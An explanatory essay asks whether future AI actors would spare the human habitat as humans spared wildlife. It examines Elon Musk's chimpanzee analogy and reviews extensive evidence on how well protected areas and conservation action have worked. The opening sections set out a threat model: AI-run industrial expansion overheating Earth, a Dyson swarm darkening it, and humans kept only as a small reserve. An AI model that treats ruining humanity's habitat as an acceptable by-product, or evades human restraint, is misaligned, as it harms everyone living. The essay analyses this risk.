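# What made wildlife conservation succeed, and whether AI systems would spare the human habitat for similar reasons

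## The argument from wildlife conservation to human survival

Wildlife conservation tries to protect wild species and their habitats from destruction by people. Its successes, though limited, give hope to some people who think about artificial intelligence (AI). Humans could have wiped out chimpanzees but did not. AI systems may one day be as much more capable than humans as humans are than chimpanzees, and perhaps they would leave humans alone too.

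Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, gave a version of this view in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* (February 2026). He told Dwarkesh Patel that human intelligence would at some point be less than 1% of all intelligence, and that humans could then hardly expect to be in charge. But he thought an AI built to understand the universe would be curious, and so would want to see where humanity goes next. Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe, and they are not expanding the range of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people had made protected zones for them: "Even though humans could exterminate all chimpanzees, we’ve chosen not to do so." When Patel asked whether this was the best case, Musk said instead that he thought Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilisation.

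Musk returned to the chimpanzees in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson released in October 2026. According to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that people do not usually go out of their way to meddle with chimpanzees in the forest, and that a future AI might have just as little interest in controlling humans. A summary on another Chinese site, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), replaces the forest with a nature reserve where people watch from a distance. In an unvisited forest, indifference protects chimpanzees only while nobody has anything to gain there, such as timber. A reserve can protect them even when people want the timber, because somebody has forbidden logging and pays guards to stop it.

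Musk has also used the same comparison as a warning. In an older interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that when one primate became much smarter than the others, it "pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat". He thought even the jungles where apes still live were something like big cages, and he called this one possible outcome for humans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they list the comparison with wildlife conservation among the hopes they have heard. They expect this hope to fail, mainly because they think AI systems would end up with strange desires of their own.

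### The setting

Conservation is a better guide to a scenario with many AI actors and no war than to one in which a single AI system turns on its makers, which is what much writing about AI and human extinction describes. An AI actor is an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that controls resources and decides how to use them. Some might work for companies or governments, and others might answer to nobody. They trade and compete with one another, and none of them sets out to kill humans.

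Palm-oil growers clear orangutan habitat because they want the land, without any hostility to orangutans. AI actors could similarly ruin the human habitat as a by-product of an industrial expansion, meaning a rapid growth of factories, mines and power plants run by AI systems, on Earth and later in space. The human habitat is the air, water, temperature, sunlight and farmland that living humans need.

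Heat is the simplest example. Nearly all the energy that factories and computers use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so the heat from industry itself hardly affects the climate today. An industry a thousand times larger would give off 20,000 terawatts, a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. By a rough calculation, that would warm the planet by about ten degrees Celsius, before counting any further warming from melting ice or extra water vapour. An industry that doubled every year would reach that size in ten years.

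This assumes that the power comes from nuclear plants or from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. But panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover roughly the whole surface of the planet, including the oceans, to produce 20,000 terawatts.

Musk expects building on this scale. He told Patel that once robots can make robots, growth becomes self-reinforcing, and that harnessing even a millionth of the Sun's energy would mean an economy about 100,000 times as large as today's, give or take a factor of ten. A millionth of the Sun's output is about two thousand times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so such an economy could not fit on Earth. Musk sees no way to launch 500 to 1,000 terawatts of solar-powered satellites a year from the ground. He would mine silicon and aluminium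 on the Moon, build the satellites there, and launch them into deep space with a mass driver, a kind of electric catapult.

Industrial growth in space would threaten the human habitat less than a thousandfold expansion on the ground, but the habitat could still be lost. Industry that ends up in space has to start on Earth, and no physical limit would force AI actors to stop building here before the air and the farmland are gone. A later Dyson swarm (a hypothetical mass of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light) would leave the Earth dark unless its builders kept a gap open or sent light back. In both cases, somebody would have to choose to give up some resources to spare the habitat, though these may be a very small share of their wealth.

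### The argument step by step

Musk's remark to Patel goes from the chimpanzees to the humans in one move. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Conservation succeeded where certain conditions held.
2. Those conditions caused the success.
3. In those respects, AI actors would stand to humans as humans stand to wildlife.
4. So AI actors would spare the human habitat.

Which conditions? There are four main candidates.

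- The land was cheap, so that protecting it cost people little.
- People grew richer, and could better afford to give something up for wildlife.
- Many people cared that wild species should go on existing, whether or not they ever got anything out of them.
- Campaigners turned this feeling into laws, and governments enforced them.

Economists would call the first condition a low opportunity cost. The opportunity cost of leaving land or another resource alone is the value of the best use given up. A woman who keeps a large garden when she could sell half of it as a building plot gives up the price of the plot, even though she hands over no money. The best use given up might be soy or cattle farming in the case of a forest, but a rocky mountain may have hardly any other use.

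The feeling in the third condition is what economists call existence value, the worth someone places on a thing's continued existence apart from any use of it. A retired teacher who will never see a blue whale but gives ten pounds a year to protect them is paying for existence value. A whale-watching company that gives the same amount is not clearly doing so, because it needs the whales for its business.

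Laws conserve wildlife mostly through protected areas, though some laws protect a species wherever it lives. A protected area is land or sea where law or custom restricts use to conserve nature. Examples include a national park where people may walk but not cut down trees, and a stretch of reef that a fishing village has agreed to leave alone.

Telling whether protection did any good requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. Someone who takes a cold remedy and feels well a week later has learned very little about the remedy, because most colds pass in a week anyway. Similarly, a park on top of a glacier may be in perfect condition after a hundred years, but no one would have farmed that land even without protection.

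This is why the argument needs a premise about what caused conservation to succeed, as well as one about the successes themselves. The conditions that caused those successes are the ones that must also hold for AI actors. If nature survived mainly on land that nobody wanted, then the laws and the affection for wildlife made little difference, and the fate of humans depends mostly on whether AI actors want the Earth. If campaigners instead won laws against profitable uses of nature, then it matters less how much AI actors would give up by sparing the human habitat, and more which of them would campaign for humans and who would make the others obey.

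Another explanation for why so many species survive is that people were unable to wipe them out. For most of history, hunters and farmers could not reach every forest or every part of the sea. Where that is the reason, survival is evidence of weak tools and not of restraint. AI actors with a vastly larger industry would have better tools.

The evidence for the three premises varies greatly in quality. Many counts of extinctions and recoveries help show how far conservation succeeded. The evidence on causes comes from comparing protected land with similar unprotected land, richer countries with poorer ones, popular animals with unpopular ones, and species before and after a law protected them. These comparisons are harder to interpret because nobody assigned parks or laws at random. There is almost nothing to count when judging how closely AI actors resemble humans. The evidence there consists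 of an estimate of how much AI actors would give up by sparing the Earth, a forecast of how fast they would grow rich compared with how fast they would do damage, and many arguments about what AI systems would value and who could hold them to a rule.

### What Musk's version leaves out

Musk's case rests partly on the claim that an AI would give up little by sparing humanity. He told Patel that getting rid of humanity would gain an AI only "a very small number" of extra robots or solar cells. This is plausible if most of the industry is in space, but less so during the years when it is all still on Earth.

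Musk also appeals to something close to existence value. He says humans are more interesting than rocks, so a curious AI would rather see humanity develop than see it gone. Patel replied that humans may not be as interesting as whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that a few more copies of the same robot would add almost nothing, whereas the information in humanity would be lost for good. This compares humans with identical robots, but an AI with such abilities could make many different things from the same matter, as Patel suggested a moment later when he spoke of a million varieties of robot. Given those alternatives, how interesting humans are seems a weaker reason to spare them, and the argument depends mostly on how few resources it would take to keep them.

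Strictly speaking, an AI that keeps humans because they are interesting to watch is using them, as a zoologist uses a colony of apes. Another of Musk's reasons is more plainly about usefulness. 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026) reports that he said on a podcast by the magazine *Tablet* that humans might become a "chimpanzee tribe" next to digital intelligence. He said they would still be civilisation's most dependable safety net, since they have proved themselves on Earth and digital superintelligence has not. This could be a good reason for a while, but it stops applying once AI systems have a long record of their own. It also doesn't require keeping many humans, since a backup population could be small.

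He proposes nothing comparable to advocacy and law. His safeguard is to train the AI to have the right values from the start, especially truth and curiosity, and the rest should follow. He told Patel that these were "only probabilities", and that trying was better than not trying. But many people would have cut down the chimpanzees' forest, and where it still stands, that is partly because other people stopped them. Protection did not depend on everyone having the right values. If there are many AI actors, the same question arises of who would stop the ones with the wrong values, because a single one can spoil the air for everybody.

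The chimpanzee example also doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Conservationists generally count a species as saved if enough of its members survive to keep it going, even if it has lost most of its range and numbers. By that standard, keeping a few thousand humans in a well-kept enclosure would be a success, even though some eight billion people would be dead or never replaced. Sparing the human habitat means keeping the Earth fit for the humans who live on it now. People can also protect a forest while farming the land around it, but a boundary can't keep out a change in temperature, so a reserve for humans would have to be either the whole planet or a sealed place with its own air.

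### How humans differ from wildlife

Humans are not wildlife, and some of the differences are obvious.

Humans built AI systems, chose their training data (much of it human writing), and tried to give them particular aims. Musk has this in mind when he imagines telling Grok, of humanity, "that's your daddy". Chimpanzees, by contrast, had no say in what people would care about.

Humans can explain what they need, object to a plan before it goes ahead, and exchange promises, whereas an orangutan depends on a human to notice that its forest is shrinking and to speak up for it.

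People and their companies and governments would own nearly all the land at the start of an industrial expansion, along with the mines and power plants, so AI actors who wanted these would have to buy, rent, or take them.

People can organise to resist, with some idea of what the other side is planning. They can switch off machines, refuse to work, pass laws and fight.

Humans also share many basic needs with the wildlife they protect. People and chimpanzees both need clean water and a tolerable climate, so people who look after a forest or a river are often looking after themselves. AI systems, by contrast, need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and have no use for farmland or oxygen.

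## How far conservation has succeeded

Conservationists use the word "success" for at least four different results:

- A species or habitat declines more slowly than it would have without help.
- A species survives that would otherwise have died out.
- A population grows back from a low point.
- A species returns to its former range, in large enough numbers to play its old role there, such as spreading seeds or keeping down its prey.

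The Mauritius kestrel, a small falcon found only on that island, is a success by some of these standards and a failure by others. Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026) retell its history in *Inevitable fates?*. Introduced predators, pesticides and the loss of forest had reduced it to four wild birds by 1974. In 1979 the conservation writer Norman Myers suggested that people might give up on the kestrel and spend the money on birds with better chances. Others kept trying to save it by controlling predators, putting out food and nest boxes, and raising young birds in captivity. The population grew to between 350 and 500 by the late 1990s but had fallen below 250 by 2021.

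This almost certainly prevented an extinction. The kestrel population is dozens of times larger than in 1974 but at least a quarter smaller than in the late 1990s, so whether it has recovered depends on which year it is compared with. The kestrel has not regained its former range, because hardly any of the island's native forest remains.

Full recovery is rare for other animals too. Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues (2025), in *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, examined the records of 67,217 animal species on the Red List. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a union of governments and civil-society groups, uses this list to classify species by their risk of extinction. The researchers found that conservation had lowered the risk for some of the most threatened species, but very few had fully recovered.

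Humans would want a better outcome from AI actors than any of these four results, namely never to decline at all. Conservation has probably achieved this for some species, but they are hard to count because there is no record of a decline that never started.

### Results compared with doing nothing

*The Positive Impact of Conservation Action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest attempt so far to measure whether conservation works. It draws on studies that tracked some measure of nature over time, such as the number of nests on a beach, and compared it with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the action. Nobody can observe a counterfactual directly, so a study of rat control might use a similar island where nobody controlled the rats.

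They found 1,445 studies, of which 186 had the necessary data. Those 186 studies contained 665 trials, because one study may measure several species. For each trial, they compared the rate of change with and without the action.

| What happened to nature under the action | Compared with no action | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| It improved | Better | 45.4% |
| It declined | Better, because the decline was slower | 20.6% |
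| It improved | Worse, because it would have improved more | 11.6% |
| It declined | Worse | 20.6% |
| | No difference | 1.8% |

Conservation action did better than inaction in 66% of the trials, the "two thirds" that most reports of the work repeat. It did worse than inaction in 32%, and nature kept declining despite the action in 41% of all trials.

Some of the failures are easy to understand. In India, people who pulled out invasive algae broke it into pieces, which drifted off and grew elsewhere. Marine reserves held fewer seahorses than unprotected water, because octopuses and other seahorse predators did well in the reserves. Protected areas without enough guards can lose more to poachers and farmers than the surrounding land does.

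Every type of action with enough trials to analyse did some good on average. Langhammer and colleagues measured the size of the effect with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between the results with and without the action, divided by the typical spread of the measurements. Controlling invasive species and troublesome native ones scored highest, at 7.07. Sustainable management of ecosystems scored 5.70, restoring habitat or reducing its loss 5.58, and protected areas 1.41. They had only five studies on the sustainable use of species, too few to tell whether it helped. The University of Oxford's press release about the research, *First-of-its-kind study definitively shows that conservation actions are effective*, describes an example from the top category. After predator management began on two islands off Florida, far more loggerhead turtles and least terns soon nested successfully there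 than on islands without it.

These scores are far above 0.8, which researchers in medicine and psychology call a large effect. But a score can be high even if few animals were saved. If a population grows by 2% a year in one place and 1% in another, and the standard deviation is 0.2 percentage points, *g* is 5, although the growth rates differ by only one percentage point. So the scores are better evidence that an effect exists than of its size.

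Langhammer and colleagues also sampled only studies in English, and half of them came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, though much of the world's wildlife lives in the tropics. Half the datasets covered less than five years. Very few studies covered pollution or adapting to climate change, the two problems most like what an industrial expansion would do to the human habitat.

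Langhammer and colleagues checked whether journals had favoured successes, and calculated that it would take 1,280 missing studies with no effect to cancel their overall result. This is reassuring about unpublished research, but it doesn't cover projects that never had a comparison group, and projects without the money and staff to monitor their results are probably worse run than those with them. Individual examples also need care. The Oxford press release includes a claim that deforestation was 74% lower in Congo Basin logging concessions with a management plan, which the news site Mongabay removed from its own report as unsubstantiated.

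Every trial took place where somebody was already trying to protect nature, so the two-thirds figure is not the chance that nature survives.

### Extinctions that people prevented

Fewer studies estimate how many species would be extinct by now without conservation. Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2021) estimate in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* that conservation prevented 28 to 48 extinctions between 1993 and 2020, including 21 to 32 of birds and 7 to 16 of mammals.

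The researchers began with all the birds and mammals on the Red List and narrowed them down to species that had fallen below 250 mature individuals, still faced threats and had received some help. After experts on each species had checked the information, 39 birds and 21 mammals remained. A panel of 28 people then assessed the birds, and another of 26 assessed the mammals. Each member estimated the probability that each species would have died out in the wild by 2020 if all conservation had stopped in 1993. They did this separately and anonymously, saw the combined results, discussed the species by telephone, and could then revise their estimates. This method, called a Delphi exercise, is meant to let people learn from one another without simply deferring to the most senior person.

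The lower count includes only species for which the panel's middle estimate was at least 90%, and the higher count includes every species above 50%. Both include nine species that were extinct in the wild at some point during the period and would have vanished without captive breeding. Fifteen bird and mammal species died out, or probably did, in the same years. So without conservation there would have been 43 to 63 extinctions, about three to four times as many as there were.

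The panel members were all co-authors of the paper, and many worked for conservation organisations. They may all have shared an optimism that anonymity would not correct. On the other hand, the count covers only birds and mammals that were already close to extinction. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions*, a later review, calls the estimate almost certainly too low, since conservation must also have saved species that never got so close.

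"Prevented" also means only that the species still existed in 2020. The count includes the vaquita, a porpoise from the Gulf of California, though scientists knew of just six in September 2018.

In a count that is easier to check, Smith and colleagues have since recorded what happened to every bird and mammal species whose wild population was below 50 at any time since 1950. Enough time had passed to judge the outcome for 141 of these species. By 2025, 39 had died out, 33 had recovered to at least 100 animals, and 69 were still below 100. Of those 69, 22 may already be gone, at least in the wild.

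Recovery was much more common among species that received the kind of help Smith and colleagues call direct action. This means dealing with whatever is killing the animals, for example by trapping rats, or breeding and moving the animals themselves. Of the 51 species that received it, 31 recovered and 6 died out. Of the 90 that did not, 2 recovered and 33 died out.

Some of this gap may exist because conservationists picked problems they knew how to solve. They can reliably remove rats from islands, but still struggle with the avian malaria that is killing forest birds in Hawaii. Smith and colleagues found no sign that the type of threat explained the results, and they showed that help usually began while a species was still in decline. A selection effect would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap between 61% and 2%.

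### What has been lost

The number of threatened species on the IUCN Red List rose from 40,084 in 2021 to 50,633 in December 2026, according to a Serbian news report, *Broj vrsta kojima preti izumiranje porastao za 10.000 za pet godina* (2026). IUCN also assessed many more species over those years, so the higher total does not by itself show a sudden collapse. The share of assessed species that are threatened is 28%, the same as Simkins and colleagues reported from the 2023 list.

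Following the same species over time is more informative. Simkins and colleagues found that six times as many species had moved to a worse category as to a better one. An older analysis of land vertebrates, summarised in *Measuring trends in extinction risk*, found 928 real changes of category between 1980 and 2008. Of these, 68 were improvements, all but four of them due to conservation. So wild species seldom recover without conservation, and the analysis also implies that the overall decline would have been at least a fifth faster without it.

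The latest updates to the IUCN Red List show both recoveries and declines. IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) reported in October 2025 that three Arctic seal species had moved closer to extinction and that more than half of all bird species were in decline. The green turtle went from Endangered to Least Concern, which The Wildlife Society credits to decades of work protecting nests and keeping turtles out of fishing gear. In April 2026, the emperor penguin and the Antarctic fur seal became Endangered. IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026) reports that the fur seal population has halved since 2000 because there is less food.

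The December 2026 update had better news of the Arabian oryx, a desert antelope that hunters had wiped out in the wild by the 1970s. Nitnaware (2026), in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*, reports that more than 1,200 mature animals now live in the wild after decades of captive breeding and releases. The same update included the first worldwide assessment of freshwater mussels and snails. Few people have ever campaigned for freshwater snails, and Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026) reports that 44% of the mussels and snails are threatened.

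Extinctions seem to have slowed. In *Unpacking the extinction crisis*, Kristen Saban and John Wiens (2025) studied the plants and animals that had died out over the past 500 years. They found that extinction rates rose over that period but have generally fallen in the last hundred years. Most of the losses were on islands, often because of invasive species, whereas the main cause on continents was habitat loss.

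Conservation may have contributed to this slowdown. But extinctions may also have slowed because many of the most vulnerable island species had died out before anyone tried to protect them. Extinctions are also recorded late. IUCN declared the slender-billed curlew extinct only in 2025, although the last confirmed sighting was in 1995. Saban and Wiens warn against projecting past rates into the future, partly because the groups that lost the most species in the past are not necessarily the ones most at risk now.

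Counts of animals look much worse than counts of species. *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend* (Price, 2026) reports an average fall of 73% in monitored vertebrate populations between 1970 and 2022. This is the average decline per population, not the share of animals lost. Suppose one population falls from 1,000 to 900 and another from 10 to 1. An index of this kind weights both equally and, using a geometric mean, gives an average fall of 70%, although the total number of animals fell by only 11%.

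Measuring the animals' total weight avoids this problem. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as humans and their domestic mammals together. The wild total has since fallen by more than half, while the total for humans and their domestic mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals' share of all mammal weight fell from about half to less than a tenth, even though only a small fraction of their species died out.

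### Comparing successes with failures

A list of successes isn't enough to show what caused them. Bolam and colleagues recorded what people had done for the species they counted as saved, and laws covered 88% of the mammals. That figure alone doesn't show that the laws helped, because laws might have covered the same share of the mammals that died out. Bolam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate what people had done for the species that were lost.

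Laws look less effective in the results of Smith and colleagues, who included the failures. They grouped laws with protected areas and public campaigns, as measures that work only by influencing people. Once they had accounted for direct action, these measures made no clear difference to whether a species recovered to 100 animals. The odds of recovery were 1.16 times as high with them as without (plausible range 0.41 to 3.16). The odds were almost nine times as high where people had tackled the cause of the decline, and between five and six times as high where they had bred or moved the animals.

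Laws could still have a large benefit, since the range is wide enough to include one. A law may be what gives conservationists access to an island or the money to clear it of rats. The species in this sample also had fewer than 50 animals left, so they often needed more than an end to the harm. Sei whales, by contrast, roughly tripled in number after most hunting stopped in the 1970s, without anyone breeding them, though they may still be 50–70% below their 1956 level. Humans would be more like the whales, because they would need AI actors only to stop damaging the air, water and farmland, not to breed them.

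Comparing successes with failures can show the effect only of conditions that varied, and some never did. The protectors were always human, and so were nearly all the actors they had to persuade or restrain. The protectors also breathed the same air as the wildlife and could appeal to feelings that most people share. Because these conditions were present in every case, the comparison can't show how much they mattered. This is a serious gap for an argument about AI actors, which may lack them.

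### Which base rate to use

A base rate is how often something happens in a broad class of cases, setting aside the details of the case at hand. Conservation has several base rates, and they support different conclusions.

Nearly all bird and mammal species survived the years from 1993 to 2020. Bolam and colleagues count 15 extinctions in that period, compared with about 17,000 species living today, which is fewer than one in a thousand. They estimate that without conservation the loss would have been about three or four in a thousand. Since nearly all species would have survived anyway, their survival is weak evidence of human restraint. Rescue mattered much more for species that had already fallen below 50 animals, of which 28% died out and 23% recovered.

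According to the *Protected Planet Report 2024* by the UN's conservation monitoring centre and IUCN, protected areas covered only 17.6% of the land and 8.4% of the sea. Much of the protected land was of little use for anything else, so not all of this protection counts as restraint. Protecting a share of the area also doesn't save the same share of what lives there. Stewart, Venditti and colleagues (2025), in *Threat reduction must be coupled with targeted recovery programmes*, estimated that removing every threat across at least half of each bird species' range would prevent only half of the projected extinctions.

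The total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half since 1850. The same proportional loss among humans today would be more than four billion people.

An analogy with conservation therefore supports a high chance that some humans would survive, but not a high chance that most would or that they would keep most of their habitat. Even the lower rates may be too high for humans. Simkins and colleagues found that species whose status improved tended to have small ranges, which people can fence, guard or clear of predators, whereas humans live on almost all of the Earth's land.

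## Cheap land and where nature was protected

Conservation may have succeeded mainly because it cost so little. On this view, governments protected land with a low opportunity cost, and much of the nature there would have survived anyway. The evidence about where governments put their parks is good, but it is harder to find out what would have happened without them.

Some of this land has always been cheap, and some became cheap later. A mountainside at 3,000 metres was never much use to farmers, so it stayed wild. A terraced hillside in southern Europe may have fed a village for centuries, until the young people left for the city and ploughing it was no longer profitable. Wild plants and animals then had to recolonise it.

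Governments have agreed to protect 30% of the land and 30% of the sea by 2030. In 2024, 17.6% of the land and 8.4% of the sea were protected. According to Protected Planet, which keeps the official figures, meeting that target would take another 16.7 million square kilometres of land, nearly the area of Russia, and 78.3 million square kilometres of sea.

### Where the parks are

Conservationists have long joked that parks consist of "rock and ice". In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) tested this in 147 countries. They divided each country into one-kilometre squares and examined which features of a square predicted whether it was protected. If a country had chosen its parks at random, none of these features would have predicted protection.

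Steep land was more likely than flat land to be protected in 107 countries and less likely in 25. The pattern was similar for land far from roads (108 countries against 26) and far from cities (107 against 33), and weaker for land high above sea level (88 against 52). Within each country, the most strictly protected parks tended to be on higher, steeper and more remote land than other protected areas.

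The result for farming was weaker. Parks were on poorer farmland in 76 countries and on better farmland in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. This counts slightly against the cheap-land explanation, since farming is the main rival use for most land. But fertile soil earns little if it is far from a market, so slope and remoteness may be better signs of a low opportunity cost than soil quality. *Global inventory of suitable, cultivable and available cropland under different scenarios*, a later worldwide survey, did find that forests on land better suited to crops are less likely to be protected.

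Governments have since promised to protect the places that matter most for wildlife, but they don't seem to have changed where they put parks. In *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations*, Venter, Magrach and colleagues compared parks created before 2004 with those created between 2004 and 2014. In both periods, governments avoided good farmland and didn't favour places with many threatened animals. The newer parks covered 85 threatened vertebrate species that no park had covered before. Well-chosen parks could have covered about 2,550 for the same cost, so a tight budget can't explain the gap. Governments seem to have been avoiding arguments with farmers rather than looking for the cheapest way to protect species.

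Two maps published around the year 2000 provide another test. Biodiversity Hotspots marked regions with more than 1,500 plant species found nowhere else and more than 70% of their habitat gone. Last of the Wild marked the largest remaining stretches of wilderness. *Global prioritization schemes vary in their impact* (Tjaden-McClement, Naidoo and colleagues, 2025) compared the marked places with similar unmarked places in the same countries. The protected share of the hotspots grew from 5.3% in 1980 to 12.1% in 2021, but it grew almost equally on the unmarked land, from 4.4% to 11.3%. In the wilderness areas, protection grew faster after the map came out, which added about 322,000 square kilometres of parks, slightly more than the area of Poland. So governments followed the map of empty places. The hotspot result is less certain, because the researchers left out 86% of the hotspot land, for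 which they found no good match.

Private owners may be even more careful than governments about which land they give up. Sharma (2025) found that private protected areas were on land with a lower risk of clearing than randomly chosen private land, and that they were more biased towards unproductive land than public protected areas were.

### "Worthless" land in the American West

The historian Alfred Runte had reached a similar conclusion in his 1979 book *National Parks* by reading the debates in the US Congress. He argues that Congress would make national parks only out of land it considered worthless. The word comes from Senator John Conness, who assured the Senate in 1864 that Yosemite was "for all public purposes worthless", though it contained some of the greatest wonders of the world.

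Supporters of Yellowstone said much the same in 1872. The geologist Ferdinand Hayden had reported that the region had frost every month and probably no valuable minerals. Senator Cornelius Cole of California asked why it needed a law: "If it cannot be occupied by man, why protect it from occupation?" Senator Lyman Trumbull replied that somebody might block the only path to the geysers and charge every visitor a fee. But he promised that Congress could repeal the law if the park got in anybody's way.

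Richard Sellars thought that Runte had taken these speeches too literally, and that politicians called land worthless mainly to get their bills passed. In *National Parks: Worthless Lands or Competing Land Values?* (1983), he pointed out that the federal park system includes a plot on Wall Street and 36 acres of central Philadelphia. Even the western parks were worth a lot to railway companies, which wanted tourists. Americans had also refused to build dams at Echo Park, in Marble Canyon and in the Grand Canyon, although the dams' supporters had promised large benefits to whole regions.

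Runte answered in the preface to the second edition of *National Parks* that Congress had used "worthless" to mean land without timber, minerals, pasture or farmland, not land where nobody could sell holiday homes. If supporters of the parks had needed to deceive their colleagues, he argued, this would only show how serious the economic objections were. He also pointed out that Congress took land back when a park turned out to be valuable. In 1905 it removed 542 square miles from Yosemite, a third of the park, to satisfy miners, loggers and graziers. It added 113 square miles elsewhere, which surveys had already shown to be high, rugged and useless. In 1913 it gave Yosemite's Hetch Hetchy Valley to San Francisco for a reservoir.

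The cuts to Yosemite are better evidence for Runte's argument than the speeches are, because the park lost land. But they don't explain later decisions. Congress allowed a dam in Hetch Hetchy in 1913 and refused dams in the Grand Canyon in 1968, when the country's demand for water and electricity was far higher. The Grand Canyon had not become a worse place for a dam in the meantime, so something other than the land's cheapness must have protected it.

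### Why parks look more effective than they are

The simplest way to measure what parks achieve is to compare how much forest disappears inside and outside them. But this comparison overstates their effect if they are on mountainous land that nobody wants, because the forest there would have survived without protection.

Suppose a country has 1,000 square kilometres of mountain forest and 1,000 of lowland forest. Over twenty years, farmers clear 2% of the mountain forest and 40% of the lowland forest. The government has turned half of the mountain forest into parks, but this doesn't change how much farmers clear. The parks lose 2% of their forest and the rest of the country loses 27%, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that the parks prevented more than nine-tenths of the clearing that would otherwise have happened inside them.

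Matching is meant to correct this. Researchers compare each piece of protected land with an unprotected piece of similar elevation, slope, soil and distance from roads. In the imaginary country, they would compare the mountain parks with the unprotected half of the mountains and correctly find no effect. In real countries, matching can correct only for differences the researchers have measured. If a government avoided protecting land where a mining company had found copper without announcing it, the parks would still seem more effective than they were.

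Costa Rica was one of the first countries where researchers tried this. In *Measuring the effectiveness of protected area networks in reducing deforestation*, Andam, Ferraro and colleagues (2008) studied its forests between 1960 and 1997. After matching, they found that about 10% of the protected forest would have disappeared without protection. The usual comparisons, which ignored differences in the land, overstated the forest saved by more than 65%.

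Joppa and Pfaff (2010), in *Global protected area impacts*, then applied matching to nearly 150 countries. According to the summary in *Forest Loss in Protected Areas and Intact Forest Landscapes*, matching made parks look less effective in 80% of the countries, but parks still reduced the loss of natural vegetation in 75% of them. Comparisons without matching therefore usually exaggerate the effect of parks.

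Protecting forest usually has a small effect on how much is lost. In Colombia, *Effects of spatial autocorrelation and sampling design* found that protected areas lost 1.54% of their forest over 15 years, while matched unprotected land lost 2.61%. Parks in the Caribbean region worked best, but that region also had the least protected forest. *Emerging Evidence on the Effectiveness of Tropical Forest Conservation* collects similar results from other countries. Protection saved about 2% of the forest in the Brazilian Amazon's protected areas between 2000 and 2008, and about 1% in Indonesia between 2000 and 2012. In Chile it saved 4–5% over 25 years compared with private land, but had no clear effect compared with other public land.

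The European Union has protected 26% of its land, apparently with no effect on plant cover. *An Evaluation of Protected Area Policies in the European Union* (Earle Grupp, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used satellite images to measure how green the land was, on a scale from 0 to 100 where forest scores about 14 points more than cropland. Areas protected since the early 1990s became 0.02 points greener than similar unprotected land, with a margin of error of about 0.14 points. If protection had stopped even 2% of the land from changing from forest to cropland, the difference would have been nearly 0.3 points, and the researchers would probably have detected it.

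They suggest two reasons. Strict rules mostly apply where few people live and the land is already green, so they forbid things that nobody was going to do. The rules are usually weak on land that people do want, and more than half of the protected area combines weak rules with land under pressure. The EU sets the targets, but national and local authorities draw the boundaries and write the rules, usually after consulting farmers and other local people. These authorities get the credit for a new protected area, while most of the benefit of protecting wildlife goes to people elsewhere. A government can therefore protect valuable land without giving up much of its use, by writing rules that forbid very little.

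But greenness is only part of what parks are for. A ban on shooting can protect lynx without changing how green a forest is, and the available animal counts were too patchy for Earle Grupp and colleagues to test such effects properly.

A park with a small effect might also still protect the land if people wanted it. *Protected Areas' Impacts on Brazilian Amazon Deforestation* explains that a well-enforced park prevents as much clearing as people would otherwise have done there, which is none where nobody wants to clear the land. In the Amazon, protected areas closer to roads prevented three to five times as much clearing as more remote ones. A review by Reynaert, Souza-Rodrigues and Van Benthem, *The Environmental Impacts of Protected Area Policy*, found the same pattern in many parts of the world, with modest effects on average and larger ones where there was pressure to develop the land.

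Southeast Asia is the best example of parks that work under pressure. Its forests face some of the heaviest demand anywhere, yet *Southeast Asian protected areas are effective in conserving forest cover* found that protected areas lost only a third as much forest between 2000 and 2018 as comparable unprotected land. In Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia, matching parks with similar unprotected land made them look more effective, which suggests that they were on land under more threat than usual. On Borneo, however, the vast majority of protected land is in rugged highlands that nobody could currently convert at a profit, according to *Comparing expedient and proactive approaches to the planning of protected area networks*. Parks there do little for the forest, though guards may still protect the animals from poachers.

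### Land that farmers left

New York State acquired much of its Adirondack forest because the owners no longer wanted it. Runte describes how they commonly cut down the trees and abandoned the land before the tax collector arrived. The state took the land in place of the unpaid taxes and made it a forest preserve in 1885. Similarly, when Congress expanded Redwood National Park in 1978, loggers had already felled most of the trees on the added land.

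In Europe this has happened on a much larger scale. Modern machinery works best on large, flat fields, so farmers have given up many small and steep ones, and trees have grown back. Earle Grupp and colleagues report that Europe's forests have expanded by more than 30% since 1900. Their results also suggest that protected areas had little to do with the more recent greening, since similar unprotected land greened just as fast. Growing cities and better-paid work elsewhere probably did more.

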